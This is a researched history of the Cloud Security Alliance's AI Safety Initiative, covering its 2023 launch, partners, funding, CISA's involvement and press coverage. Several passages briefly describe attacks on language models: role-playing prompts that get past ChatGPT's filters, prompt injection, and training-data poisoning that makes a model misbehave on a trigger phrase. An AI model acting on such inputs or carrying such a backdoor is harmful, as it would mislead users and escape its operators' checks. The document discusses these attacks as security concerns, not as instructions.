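# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative: its launch in December 2023 and its founding partners

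## The Cloud Security Alliance from 2008 to the summer of 2023

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a US non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, launched the AI Safety Initiative on 12 December 2023. The initiative is a programme of guidance, training and certification for organisations that use AI. Its partners were Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, also joined, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2023).

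Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of running one's own machines. A company that moves its customer records to the cloud hands them to a supplier whose buildings and staff it will probably never see, and it must decide whether that supplier is safe enough. Most of CSA's work before 2023 was about that decision. Its first plan for AI was to extend the tools it already had to AI suppliers.

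### How CSA began

The idea for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) goes back to about 2007, when Jim Reavis, later its chief executive, heard the author Daniel Burrus speak about solving tomorrow's problems today. Reavis was learning about cloud computing at the time and expected companies to adopt it before their security staff had "a defensible set of best practices" to show managers and auditors, according to SC Media's *Listen how one infosec leader saw cloud security issues coming*.

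According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *History*, Reavis called for work on securing the cloud in a November 2008 talk on emerging trends at the ISSA CISO Forum in Las Vegas, a meeting for heads of corporate information security. He and Nils Puhlmann then outlined a mission and a strategy, and they formalised the founding in a series of meetings with industry leaders in early December. The founders met reactions from scepticism to laughter, according to HostingAdvice's *Solving Tomorrow's Problems Today*. Zscaler's *CSA's mission* lists Philippe Courtot, the chief executive of the security company Qualys, and Jay Chaudhry, the founder of Zscaler, among the people at the founding meetings. Both companies became backers.

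The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) went public on 31 March 2009 with a release promising a formal launch at the RSA Conference, the security industry's big annual meeting in San Francisco (Cloud Security Alliance, 2009). It launched three weeks later and released a white paper, *Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing*. Dozens of volunteers had worked on the paper, which advised both customers and providers in 15 subject areas, or "domains" (Cloud Security Alliance, 22 April 2009).

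Christofer Hoff, a founding member of CSA, called it a forum where providers and customers could discuss cloud security and help to write guidance. "It's not a standards body," he wrote in a blog post that Taft quoted in *New Cloud Security Alliance Forms* (2009). By 2023, CSA's press releases described it as the world's leading organisation for "defining standards, certifications, and best practices" in the field. Its role had in fact changed, mostly between 2010 and 2013.

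CSA does not always give the same founding year. Its history page dates the founding to December 2008 and the incorporation to 2009. CSA counts its anniversaries from 2009. *A Decade of Vision* (Reavis, 2019) marked the tenth in March 2019, and *2024* (Reavis, 2023) called 2024 the fifteenth anniversary year. *CSA Community Spotlight* (Theimer, 2024), a post on CSA's site, also gives 2009 as the founding year. This explains why the December 2023 announcement refers to CSA's "14-year history", although counting from the Las Vegas talk would give fifteen years.

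### Who pays for it

Three security companies, PGP Corporation, Qualys and Zscaler, supported CSA at the start as "founding charter companies". ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information systems, joined as a founding affiliate member. Bigger companies soon joined too, and in a later release CSA listed HP, McAfee, RSA, VMware and Verizon Business among its new members, so companies that sold cloud and security products were helping to fund CSA early on.

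For US tax purposes, CSA is a "business league" under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* defines a business league as an association of people that exists to promote their common business interest. Its activities must improve conditions for one or more lines of business, no private shareholder may receive its earnings, and it must have meaningful support from members. Trade associations are business leagues. Unlike gifts to a charity, gifts to CSA are not tax-deductible. CSA's legal purpose is to serve a trade, but it gives away much of its guidance, which may well benefit people outside that trade.

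Revenue grew from $1.5 million in 2011 to $9.4 million in 2023, according to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* page. None of the 2023 money came from donations. The breakdown on Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance* page, which draws on the same filing, is more informative:

| Source of revenue, 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Membership | $4.55 million |
| Certification and training | $2.30 million |
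| Sponsorship and events | $0.75 million |
| Research | $0.72 million |
| Other, including investments | $1.04 million |

Membership and certification together made up nearly three-quarters of the total. The filing lists membership as a single sum, so it does not show what Amazon or any other company paid.

CSA had limited money when it turned to AI. In 2022 it spent $1.8 million more than it took in. It did better in 2023, but its liabilities at the end of that year still exceeded its assets by $1.1 million. About two-thirds of those liabilities were deferred revenue, which is money received for services still to come, so the shortfall is less alarming than it sounds. Revenue then slipped to $8.8 million in 2024, the first full year of the AI Safety Initiative, so any new money from the launch was not enough to raise the total.

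### From guidance to certification

The 2009 white paper identified issues to consider but gave customers no way to compare providers. Over the next four years, CSA developed the tools they needed to do so, each building on the one before.

The Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) came first, in April 2010. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can adopt and an auditor can check. For example, a control might require a cloud provider to close an employee's access to customer files on the day the employee leaves. Version 1.0 of the matrix was a free spreadsheet of 98 controls based on the 2009 guidance, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix is Released* (2010). CSA marked each control as the responsibility of the provider, the customer or both. It also matched the controls to existing rules, including the payment-card industry's security standard and HIPAA,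 the US law on health records, so that a company already following those rules could see where they overlapped with the matrix.

In September 2010 CSA added a credential for individuals, the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK). Candidates sat an exam on the CSA guidance and on a paper by ENISA, the European Union's network security agency. The regular price was $295, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2010) called low. In the same release Dave Cullinane, then head of security at eBay, said that eBay planned to require its security staff to earn the certificate. His endorsement was not independent, since he was a founding member of CSA and appears as its chairman in later tax filings.

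A month later, the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire turned the matrix's contents into questions. The Cloud Security Alliance (2010) described it as a list of yes-or-no questions that a customer or an auditor might ask a provider. In the example above, the question would be "Do you close an employee's access on the day the employee leaves?"

Each customer still had to put the questionnaire to providers itself. A company comparing six providers got six sets of documents, each with its own wording, and had to translate them into common terms before it could compare them. According to Network Computing, CSA created the Security, Trust and Assurance Registry (STAR) to address this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Rolls Out Security Trust and Assurance Registry on Cloud Providers* (2011) announced STAR on 4 August 2011 as a free public website. A provider would fill in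 the questionnaire, by then more than 140 questions long, or write a report on how it met the matrix, and anyone could read the result.

In this self-assessment, the provider answers "yes" to the question about departing employees, and the answer goes on the registry. Channel Futures' *CSA Registry Strives for Security Transparency of Providers* (2011) objected within days that vendors write the entries themselves and CSA does not gather the information. CSA did approve entries before publishing them, according to InfoQ's *Amazon Registers AWS with CSA STAR* (2012), but approving a form is much less thorough than inspecting a data centre. The entry still has some value, because a provider that gives a false "yes" does so in public, where customers can later find it.

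CSA had promised to have the registry online by the end of 2011, and its history page puts the launch in 2012. Providers were slow to sign up. Six months after the August announcement, only Microsoft Office 365, Mimecast and Solutionary had joined. After a year the registry had about a dozen providers, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft Azure. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the five launch partners of 2023, had therefore been using CSA's scheme for more than a decade.

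CSA addressed the self-assessment problem by adding outside audits. Dark Reading's *Industry initiative offers cloud providers a trusted global certification scheme* described three planned levels of STAR, from lowest to highest: self-assessment, certification by an independent body, and certification based on continuous monitoring, which CSA was still developing. In September 2013, the Cloud Security Alliance (2013) launched the second level, STAR Certification, with BSI, the British standards body. To pass, a provider had to meet both ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and the criteria in the matrix. An accredited auditor scored the provider in 11 areas, and the result was no award, bronze, silver or gold.

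In the example, an auditor might ask for the names of everyone who left in the past year, pick twenty and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. If three accounts had stayed open for a month, the auditor would find out regardless of the answers on the questionnaire. The audit still covers only the controls on the list and the records the auditor examined. CSA and BSI warned in their release that "no certification can ever guarantee information is 100% secure".

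CSA counted more than 100 entries in the registry in 2015, and its *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone* later reported 1,000. Version 4 of the matrix added more than 60 controls in January 2021, according to Vumetric's *Cloud Controls Matrix v4 adds 60+ new cloud security controls* (2021). The registry counts measure how many providers took part, not whether they had fewer breaches than providers that stayed off the list.

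### An early tie to the White House

CISA's part in the 2023 launch had a precedent on 14 February 2011, when Vivek Kundra, the White House's chief information officer, spoke at the CSA Summit in San Francisco about moving federal computing to the cloud. The White House used the summit to announce its federal cloud strategy, according to CSA's history page, which lists the event as a milestone.

That slightly overstates the talk's importance, because the strategy was already public when Kundra presented it to an audience with an obvious interest in it. A library record for *Federal cloud computing strategy* (Kundra, 2011) dates the document to 8 February, and ExecutiveGov reported on the day of the speech that Kundra had released it the week before. The Cloud Security Alliance (2011) had billed the talk more carefully, as a keynote in which Kundra would outline the government's vision.

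*Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (Kundra, 2011), the slides for the talk, estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly computing spending could move to the cloud. According to Dark Reading's *White House CIO Lays Out 'Cloud First' Strategy*, Kundra also complained that making every agency certify a vendor separately was inefficient and gave no assurance of better security, and he asked for one central process. Less than six months later, CSA announced STAR, its own attempt to spare customers repeated checks. Nothing in the record directly connects Kundra's request to STAR, but the government and CSA were plainly worried about the same problem.

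### The turn to AI in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity* (Reavis, 2023), posted on 31 January 2023, proposes that CSA write a white paper on ChatGPT "in short order". The post divides the subject into four parts: how attackers could use ChatGPT, how defenders could use it, how someone could attack it to make it give bad results, and how a business could use it securely. Reavis had ChatGPT write a first draft of the paper. The post also recalls a 2021 demonstration in which researchers with the Singapore government used AI to improve phishing emails, but it misidentifies their system as ChatGPT, which did not exist yet.

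The paper, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, came out as a release candidate at the RSA Conference on 24 April 2023. It kept Reavis's four parts and listed over a dozen ways for a security team to use the tool. The outline in the conference slides, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023), covers a security department's concerns, from the limitations of ChatGPT to "malicious prompts" and future attacks. It has no heading on whether advanced AI systems might escape human control.

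CSA released the paper with a call for volunteers to help draw up an AI roadmap. In that call, Reavis made the argument on which the later initiative rests. He said CSA expected that "market adoption of AI will parallel cloud adoption trends" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023), and that most customers would get AI through the cloud. A typical company already had to check a handful of big infrastructure providers and thousands of smaller ones selling software over the internet, and the smaller ones were the bigger problem. If customers adopted AI the same way, they would need the same kind of help, so CSA should extend its control frameworks and certifications or create new ones.

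This was a sensible forecast of how AI would be delivered. People were already using ChatGPT over the internet, and other companies could build OpenAI's models into their own products. A lot of the old controls carry over easily, because an AI company also has to stop former employees from reading its files. The analogy is weaker for the model's own behaviour. An auditor can check whether a provider closed an account on time, but it is much harder to check that a language model will not give dangerous advice to a user who words a request in an unusual way, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable test for that. Reavis allowed for this difficulty with the phrase "extend and/or create", but he did not say how large it was.

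On 20 July 2023 CSA appointed Caleb Sima as Chair of the AI Safety Initiative (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023), so the programme had its name almost five months before its formal launch. Sima's job was to develop CSA's AI strategy and recommend a set of guidance documents.

Sima, the new chair, had a strong record in corporate security, but it included no research on AI safety. According to SC Media's *Caleb Sima*, Sima had founded the security companies SPI Dynamics, which HP bought, and Bluebox, which Lookout bought, and had run a third, Armorize, which Proofpoint bought. Sima then worked at the bank Capital One and the data and machine-learning company Databricks before becoming chief security officer at Robinhood, the share-trading app. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Caleb Sima* profile also lists a period at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

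That fits what CSA seems to have meant by "safety". Sima said in July that the mission was to work out how AI's peculiarities "align with our existing safety principles, and where we need to innovate", and to help organisations use AI "safely and confidently". On this reading, the programme was meant to protect the organisations that adopt AI and anyone whose data they hold. SC Media's profile calls it the "AI Security Initiative", which would have been a more exact name for the work CSA had published by then.

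CSA published the finished version of the ChatGPT paper on 2 August, the first day of an online AI summit it had organised, and filed it under the AI Safety Initiative. The programme now had a chair, a website and a first publication. CSA had not named any AI company as a partner when it announced Sima's appointment.

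## What the announcement of 12 December 2023 said

CSA named its five partners in a short press release on 12 December 2023, and Redmondmag's *AI Safety Initiative Formed by the Cloud Security Alliance* (2023) reported the news the same day. CSA does not seem to have announced the initiative in November, so 12 December is the right date for the launch, but work had begun earlier. The programme had had a chair since July, and the earliest working-group meeting on CSA's calendar was on 30 October.

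### The aims

In the release, the Cloud Security Alliance promised to write and openly share guidelines on AI safety and security. It would start with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, pictures or computer code. Customers "regardless of their size" would get tools, templates and know-how for using AI in a safe, ethical and compliant way.

Small organisations probably had the most to gain from this. A dental practice that wants a chatbot to book appointments is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge the chatbot's supplier. A good template would list the questions to ask the supplier and the patient details to keep out of the system.

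CSA also wanted to connect government rules with what companies do day to day by following regulations and adding "agile industry standards". Its Cloud Controls Matrix already did something similar for cloud computing.

Finally, CSA said it was designing its safeguards for current generative AI so that they would also help people prepare for "much more powerful AI systems". It did not explain how. Some safeguards should carry over well, such as a limit on which files an AI system may open or change, which matters more as the system becomes more capable. But a rule about what staff may paste into a chatbot would do little about a powerful system that pursues the wrong goal. The release does not mention that kind of failure. Misuse is the only danger it specifies at all, although it refers to "immense risks" and "significant peril".

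The copy of the announcement that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) sent out through Business Wire, a press release distribution service, includes CSA's one-sentence summary. The summary covers the tools, templates and know-how for companies but omits the more powerful systems, which suggests that helping companies was the aim that mattered most.

The line under the headline lists education, "professional credentialing" (certificates for individuals) and "organizational certification" among the things already under way, but the body of the release has nothing more about any of them. The omission is notable because CSA sells training and certification, and the free guidelines would presumably give it something new to teach and certify.

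### "Industry self-regulation"

CSA gave a slightly different list of aims on the initiative's web page. A copy from April 2024, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative*, has four:

- to create trusted best practices for AI and make them freely available, starting with generative AI;
- to give customers of all sizes the confidence to "accelerate responsible adoption";
- to complement governments' AI assurance programmes with "a healthy degree of industry self-regulation";
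- to address ethical issues and effects on society as AI advances over the next several years.

SecurityWeek's *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the announcement, quoted the wording, so it dates from the launch.

Self-regulation means that an industry's companies write, and sometimes enforce, their own rules where a government might otherwise do so. The press release does not use the term and has only milder language about bridging "policy and practice". CSA wrote "complement", so it was proposing to work alongside governments rather than replace them. Its STAR registry, which cloud providers join voluntarily, already worked this way.

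There was a reasonable case for doing the same with AI. Governments had few rules specifically for generative AI at the end of 2023, and volunteers can usually revise a guideline faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the five partners all sold AI products or services that the guidelines would cover, so they had reason to prefer rules they already met. CSA did not say in the release who would settle a disagreement between, for example, a volunteer who wanted a strict safeguard and a partner that found it expensive.

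In the release, CSA wanted customers to deploy AI safely. The web page also adds the commercial goal of getting them to adopt it faster. Good guidance can serve both goals by removing needless fears, but they conflict if the honest advice to a customer is to wait.

### The four working groups

The release lists four research groups and reports that they had begun to meet, but it does not describe them. The descriptions of their purposes here come from CSA's later web pages, so they may differ from what members heard in December 2023.

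The AI Technology and Risk group follows new AI technology and tries to forecast the threats and weaknesses that come with it. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *AI Technology and Risk* page describes the group as a "knowledge hub" and a body for managing risk. CSA had scheduled a meeting of the group for 30 October.

The AI Governance & Compliance group had the most political brief. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance & Compliance* page, it aims to "shape policy, influence legislation" and create benchmarks for the industry. That goes well beyond the release, which describes the initiative as following government rules. The group's fortnightly meetings were due to start on 16 November.

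The AI Controls group had the task closest to CSA's earlier work. According to CSA's *AI Controls Framework* page, the group aims to produce a set of control objectives for organisations that develop, manage or use AI. A control objective is the result that a safeguard should achieve, such as "only authorised staff can change the model". The objectives cover safety, privacy, transparency, accountability and explainability only "as far as they relate to cybersecurity". Bad medical advice from a chatbot would therefore be in scope if an attacker's tampering caused it, but might not be if the cause was poor training by the developer.

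This group seems to have been the least settled at launch. CSA published the group's charter on 21 March 2024, more than three months later. The summary on the page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Framework Working Group Charter 2024* (2024) repeats the Technology and Risk group's description almost word for word and does not mention controls, possibly because of a copying mistake.

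The fourth group was AI Organizational Responsibilities. The Cloud Security Alliance's page of the same name describes its job as defining roles within security teams and working out how AI changes them. For example, the group might ask what people who detect and respond to attacks now need to know about AI. Its calendar began on 20 November.

The calendars therefore show that the governance and responsibilities groups could each have met twice by 12 December. They record only planned meetings, not attendance, but they support CSA's statement that the groups had started.

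### 1,500 participants, 110 chapters and two events

CSA reported more than 1,500 "expert participants" and called this the most for any initiative in its history. CSA's first white paper, in 2009, had involved dozens of volunteers. CSA did not explain in the release how it counted the participants or what made them experts.

CSA said on the April 2024 page that anyone could join a working group, including people who only wanted to listen "as a fly on the wall". A member could spend as little as 15 minutes helping to review a nearly finished paper. The figure of 1,500 is therefore good evidence of interest in the subject, but it doesn't reliably show how many people were doing the work. Redmondmag described all 1,500 as "working in" the four groups, which is more than CSA had claimed.

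CSA also said it was mobilising its 110 local chapters around the world to involve people working on AI in their countries or regions. It again gave no numbers for what the chapters would do.

The announcement promised progress reports and speakers at two events, an online AI summit on 17 and 18 January 2024 and a one-day summit at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 6 May. Neither event was a deadline for a publication. By April, CSA expected over 1,300 people at the San Francisco summit.

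### The five launch partners

CSA listed the companies alphabetically, so the order does not reflect their importance. Three of them supplied statements, each from a senior security executive rather than a researcher who studies the safety of AI models.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, began by saying that the company's models are "designed to be helpful, honest, and harmless". Clinton offered Anthropic's expertise for guidelines that the wider industry could use, and supported work on current generative models "with an eye toward more advanced AI down the line". Of the three company statements, this is the only one that presents more advanced AI as something to prepare for. It is also the only one that offers anything specific, although it doesn't specify what form the expertise would take.

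Phil Venables, the chief information security officer of Google Cloud, said that CSA shared Google's belief that generative AI will advance in the long term when companies, government and academia "align around industry standards". He tied this belief to the Secure AI Framework, which Google had released earlier in 2023. Google therefore had an interest in seeing the new guidelines agree with its own framework. Such agreement could also help customers, who gain little from two frameworks that contradict each other.

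Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, called security "the foundation of trustworthy, safe, and responsible AI". He saw an opportunity for new security frameworks and predicted that the coalition's guidelines would "set standards that help ensure AI systems are built to be secure". This was the boldest forecast of the three. CSA evidently liked the sentence, because it was at the top of the initiative's web page in April 2024 and still heads CSA's *AI Safety Working Group* page in 2026.

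Knight's order of priorities is open to question, because a model can be secure, in that outsiders cannot break into or misuse it, and still mislead its users. Clinton's three adjectives describe how the model itself behaves, which security controls do not guarantee. Both views fit under the word "safety", and CSA did not choose between them in the release.

CSA listed Amazon and Microsoft as partners but printed no statement from either. It gave no reason, though a slow approval process may explain it. Both companies already knew the organisation well through its STAR registry. Some later lists of the partners omit Amazon, but it was one of the original five.

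### What the release leaves out

CSA did not mention money or say whether the companies had paid for their place or lent staff. It also did not define "partnership". Clinton's offer of expertise comes closest to describing what a partner would do.

The release contains no binding commitments. The partners did not promise to follow the guidelines, submit to an audit or publish anything about their own systems. A launch partner therefore took on fewer obligations than a company listed in the STAR registry, since listed companies have to make public statements about their own practices.

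The release gives no deadlines for the guidelines. According to Duo's *New Initiative Seeks to Bring Collaboration to AI Security*, Reavis gave a reporter a rough timetable that included a framework of AI controls within a year. Caleb Sima, the initiative's chair, wrote in the release that collaboration between competitors "has enabled us to build the best recommendations for the industry". This suggests that some of the work was already done, but the release does not list any recommendations.

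Omissions like these are normal in a press release and do not mean that there were no agreements. But no one can use the text to check whether Google or OpenAI did what it agreed to do.

### CISA, the NSA and the "other governments"

CSA described the companies' role differently from the government's. It said it launched the initiative "in partnership with" the five companies, and that a coalition of experts from CISA, other governments, universities and various industries "joined" them. CISA is the only government agency named in the release. CSA did not say which other governments were involved or how many.

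Jen Easterly, CISA's director, called AI the most transformative technology "of our lifetimes" in a statement. Easterly said that "partnerships" like this one could reduce the risk of misuse through education and good practice, and that it was most important for people to design, develop and deploy AI to be safe and secure. The statement is a clear public endorsement, but it does not commit CISA to adopt the guidelines, pay for them or assign a particular number of staff.

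A week after the launch, one trade report added the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, to the list of members. Neither CSA's release nor its April 2024 web page mentions the NSA, though the web page does name Easterly and CISA. Redmondmag's and Duo's launch reports also named only CISA. The phrase "other governments" would be an odd way to refer to a second American agency.

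The mistake, if it was one, is understandable because the NSA had just published AI security guidelines with CISA. Its press release on the guidelines, NSA (2023), does not mention the Cloud Security Alliance. Anyone could join a working group, so NSA employees could have joined as individuals, but there is no good evidence that the agency took part officially.

### CISA's own AI work that autumn

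CISA was already working on AI when it joined. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Department of Homeland Security several tasks, and on 14 November CISA published its first AI roadmap. CISA's *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists five lines of work: using AI in the agency's own operations, helping others adopt secure AI systems, protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water from attackers who use AI, cooperating with other agencies and countries, and building its staff's expertise.

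CISA (2023) planned to work with industry mainly through an existing AI working group of technology companies, set up in March 2023, and JCDC.AI, a new part of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The agency and companies use the Collaborative to plan their response to cyber threats. CISA also intended to share information on AI-driven threats through its "partnerships and working groups" more generally, and CSA's initiative would fit that description. The agency proposed to measure this work partly by counting its publications and "engagements", and sending experts to CSA was an easy way to add an engagement.

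CISA's roadmap is based on nearly the same argument Reavis made in April about AI and the cloud. CISA wrote that AI's security problems resemble those of older software and that "fundamental security practices still apply". CISA and the Cloud Security Alliance therefore both planned to extend their existing tools.

CISA's "secure by design" policy makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for making a product safe before selling it, whereas CSA's release is mostly about equipping the customer. In the dental practice example, CISA would want the supplier to deliver a chatbot that keeps patient records private from the first day. CSA would also give the practice a checklist for finding out whether the supplier had done so. The approaches can work together, but a checklist is a poor substitute for a safe product.

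The same policy shaped the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA (2023) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released on 26 November with the backing of 23 organisations. The agencies argue that users often cannot see enough of an AI system to judge its risks, so component providers should take responsibility for users' security. They divide their advice into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

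The guidelines are much more specific than CSA's release. They describe attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a language model text that makes it behave in unintended ways, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. But Groll, a reporter for the security news site CyberScoop, found them "thin on technical detail". CSA could fill that gap if it managed to write AI equivalents of its detailed, checkable controls for cloud computing.

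CSA's partners had also helped with the government's document. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 17 contributors in a copy on an FBI website. That copy does not include Amazon, but AI Business' *Build More Secure AI* listed it as a contributor when the guidelines came out. So at least four of the five companies had worked with CISA on AI security shortly before they appeared beside it in CSA's release. (The "CSA" in the guidelines is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, not the Cloud Security Alliance.)

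On the morning of the launch, a House subcommittee held a hearing on CISA's role in securing AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists witnesses from Protect AI, IBM, Hitachi Vantara and SentinelOne, and none from the launch partners. The Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, welcomed the roadmap and the guidelines and said that AI is software "at its core", so CISA should build it into existing programmes instead of creating new ones. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, was pleased that the roadmap had not tried to "reinvent the wheel", and urged colleagues to reject cuts to the agency's budget. Neither mentioned CSA's initiative in his opening remarks, and the shared date may well be a coincidence.

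## What journalists reported and what CSA's leaders told them

Trade publications for security staff, IT managers and government contractors reported the launch in December 2023, but general newspapers and broadcasters seem to have given it little or no coverage. Most of the reports relied heavily on the press release. Two interviews with Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, and one with Caleb Sima, the initiative's chair, are more useful because the two men had to explain what they meant by "safety".

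### The news reports

SecurityWeek mostly repeated CSA's wording. SiliconANGLE's *Big tech's AI leaders team up with the Cloud Security Alliance* (2023) did the same but added two mistakes. It described CSA as "dedicated to understanding all facets of artificial intelligence", although CSA had spent most of its history on the cloud. It also reported that the initiative would create assurance programmes for governments, when CSA had only offered to complement the programmes that governments run themselves.

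*Cloud Security Alliance, Partners Launch AI Safety Initiative* (Cooper, 2024), a short ExecutiveGov story, also restated the release. The page is now dated 17 May 2024, but ExecutiveGov almost certainly published the story in the week of the launch, because the text dates CSA's announcement to "Tuesday" and includes an invitation to a conference on 21 March.

Kurt Mackie of Redmondmag went further and described the paper CSA had already published on AI, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*. The paper explains how an attacker could ask ChatGPT to find weaknesses in a sample of code or to write phishing emails, and how role-playing prompts can get past its filters. Mackie noted that it had some general advice, such as auditing the use of AI, but no specific guidelines on how organisations could use generative AI securely, only the promise of a follow-up. CSA had advertised the paper as covering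 "guidelines for responsible usage", so his observation was a useful check on that description, though he did not present it as a criticism. He made the same observation in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort* (Mackie, 2023), a shorter version of the story for a sister publication.

Redmondmag dated the paper to August 2023, which is correct for the finished version, but CSA had released a draft in April. CSA therefore first published on ChatGPT five months after its release, not eight months after, as a reader of the story would think.

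Another trade report, which added the NSA to the list of members, compared the initiative with other AI programmes of 2023. The closest was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced in July. All of CSA's launch partners except Amazon were therefore in the Forum. It focused on the safe development of "frontier" models, which OpenAI described as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. CSA was mainly concerned with how customers use existing models, so the four companies could belong to both groups without duplicating work. CSA's announcement may have had so little on the most severe dangers partly because the companies had already set up a group for those.

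Nobody seems to have published a serious criticism of the launch at the time. A similar group, the Coalition for Secure AI, was criticised more the next year. All five companies were among its founding members, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). TechRadar's *What the Coalition for Secure AI means for the AI industry* reported several objections, including that the giants might create rules that favour themselves and shut out new competitors, and that a membership of mostly large technology companies was too narrow. The worry about self-serving rules applies equally to CSA's initiative, but the worry about narrow membership is weaker there because anyone could join a CSA working group. The lack of criticism in December 2023 probably means that few people outside the industry had noticed the launch, rather than that they approved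 of it.

One warning came from inside CSA, whose blog published *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Huang, 2024) in March 2024. Ken Huang, who co-chaired two of the initiative's working groups, wrote that a handful of large technology companies had significant control over advanced AI, that trusting them too much to regulate themselves "may be unwise", and that the need for strong regulation and oversight was becoming clearer. Huang did not apply this to the initiative, but its partners were companies of this kind, and it was promising a healthy degree of self-regulation on its website.

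### What they meant by "safety"

Mike Vizard interviewed Reavis for a Techstrong video at the start of 2024. He opened by saying that everybody was talking about AI safety, but "it's not clear to me what they're doing about it", and asked Reavis what the goal was.

Reavis replied that CSA would create best practices, education and certifications, so that organisations could show they were using AI responsibly and safely. His answer covers CSA's products, but not which harms they should prevent or how anyone would find out whether they had prevented them. A company could earn a certificate by following CSA's guidance even if that guidance were wrong.

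Sima was more exact in an interview with Pure AI, a trade site, where he argued that about 95% of protecting AI is ordinary security and only about 5% is specific to AI. His example was a model stored as a file. Companies have to decide who may open, copy or replace that file, as they have done with payroll records for decades, but checking whether someone has tampered with the model is new.

The second task is hard because the familiar check doesn't catch every attack. A company can detect a swapped file by recording a digital fingerprint of the original and comparing it with the fingerprint of the file it has now. But if an attacker corrupted the data the model learned from before the file existed, the fingerprints will match, and the model may still misbehave whenever a certain phrase comes up. Nobody can find the problem by reading the file, because it consists of a huge quantity of numbers.

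Sima's percentages are best taken as a rule of thumb. Chiodi notes in *The AI Episode*, a podcast interview with Sima, that Sima had spent two decades in the security industry, and 95% is believable as a description of a security department's work. Many organisations would be safer if they just applied their existing rules to their AI systems. But the other 5% of the work could easily account for much more than 5% of the danger, because the department has no tested methods for it.

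Sima also said that whether AI would take over, or take people's jobs, was a separate question from the work he was describing. This excludes much of what AI researchers call safety, especially whether a very capable system would pursue the goals that people intend. Huang used the terms differently. He defined AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, and AI safety as concerning human well-being, ethics and the values of society, including the problem of giving powerful systems the right goals. Despite its name, the initiative was focusing on security first, he wrote, and its "long-term objective" was to cover both.

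Sima's line is hard to maintain in one respect because, as he correctly predicted, models soon began to act as well as write. A dental practice's chatbot that can only write may tell a patient the wrong time, but one with access to the calendar may cancel a week of appointments. Ordinary security measures help by limiting what the chatbot can change. But the practice also needs to know whether the chatbot will do what its staff meant, and for a system that acts, that question can't be left to the people who worry about AI taking over.

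Vizard also said there was "a world of difference" between protecting a model from flaws in the underlying software and stopping someone from using it for redlining, which means denying people loans or services because of the neighbourhood they live in. Reavis agreed and said CSA probably needed more working groups. He then talked mostly about how a business manages the risk of AI that it builds or buys. On redlining itself, he said people should be able to see how a system reached its answer.

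That would be more useful to a regulator who already suspects a lender than to an applicant who never learns that a model was involved. A lending model that discriminates without an attacker's interference might also fall outside the AI Controls group's cybersecurity remit.

Reavis expected a long contest of "AI versus AI" with attackers. Several companies had told him that AI could scan published code for weaknesses faster than anything before it, so a company would have to scan its own code before someone else did. He acknowledged that he had so far seen fewer prompt injection attacks than he had expected. He said attackers might not have caught up yet, or might be waiting until more people depended on AI, but he had no evidence for either explanation.

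### Why Reavis rejected a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Reavis replied on CSA's blog on 24 April, the day CSA released the draft of its ChatGPT paper. Theimer (2023) quotes the main passage in *How CSA is Addressing AI and ChatGPT*, a post on CSA's members' forum.

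Reavis had two reasons. He thought that "someone is going to cheat" to get ahead or at least catch up, and that generative AI was impressive, but not in the take-over-the-world way of the film *The Matrix*. He wanted people to work hard on best practices for the AI that existed then, and developers to apply the lessons to later models. He wrote that perhaps "raising a good AI child will create a responsible AI adult".

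The point about cheating is a good argument against a voluntary pause, but a weaker one against a pause that governments enforce with inspections. It also raises some doubt about CSA's own plan, because a company that would cheat on a pause could ignore best practices too. Reavis could fairly reply that fewer companies would be tempted to, because following best practices is much less of a burden than stopping work.

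By the interview with Vizard, Reavis no longer held to his second reason and was saying that AI would become more and more powerful, "maybe a lot sooner than we think". He still opposed stopping, now citing an argument he had heard on a podcast from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. As Reavis paraphrased it, developers have to build the guardrails while everyone is adopting and developing AI, because people keep finding new uses and new problems. CSA would publish guidance, see what went wrong and revise it. Starting early would also put a working system of governance in place by the time stronger models came.

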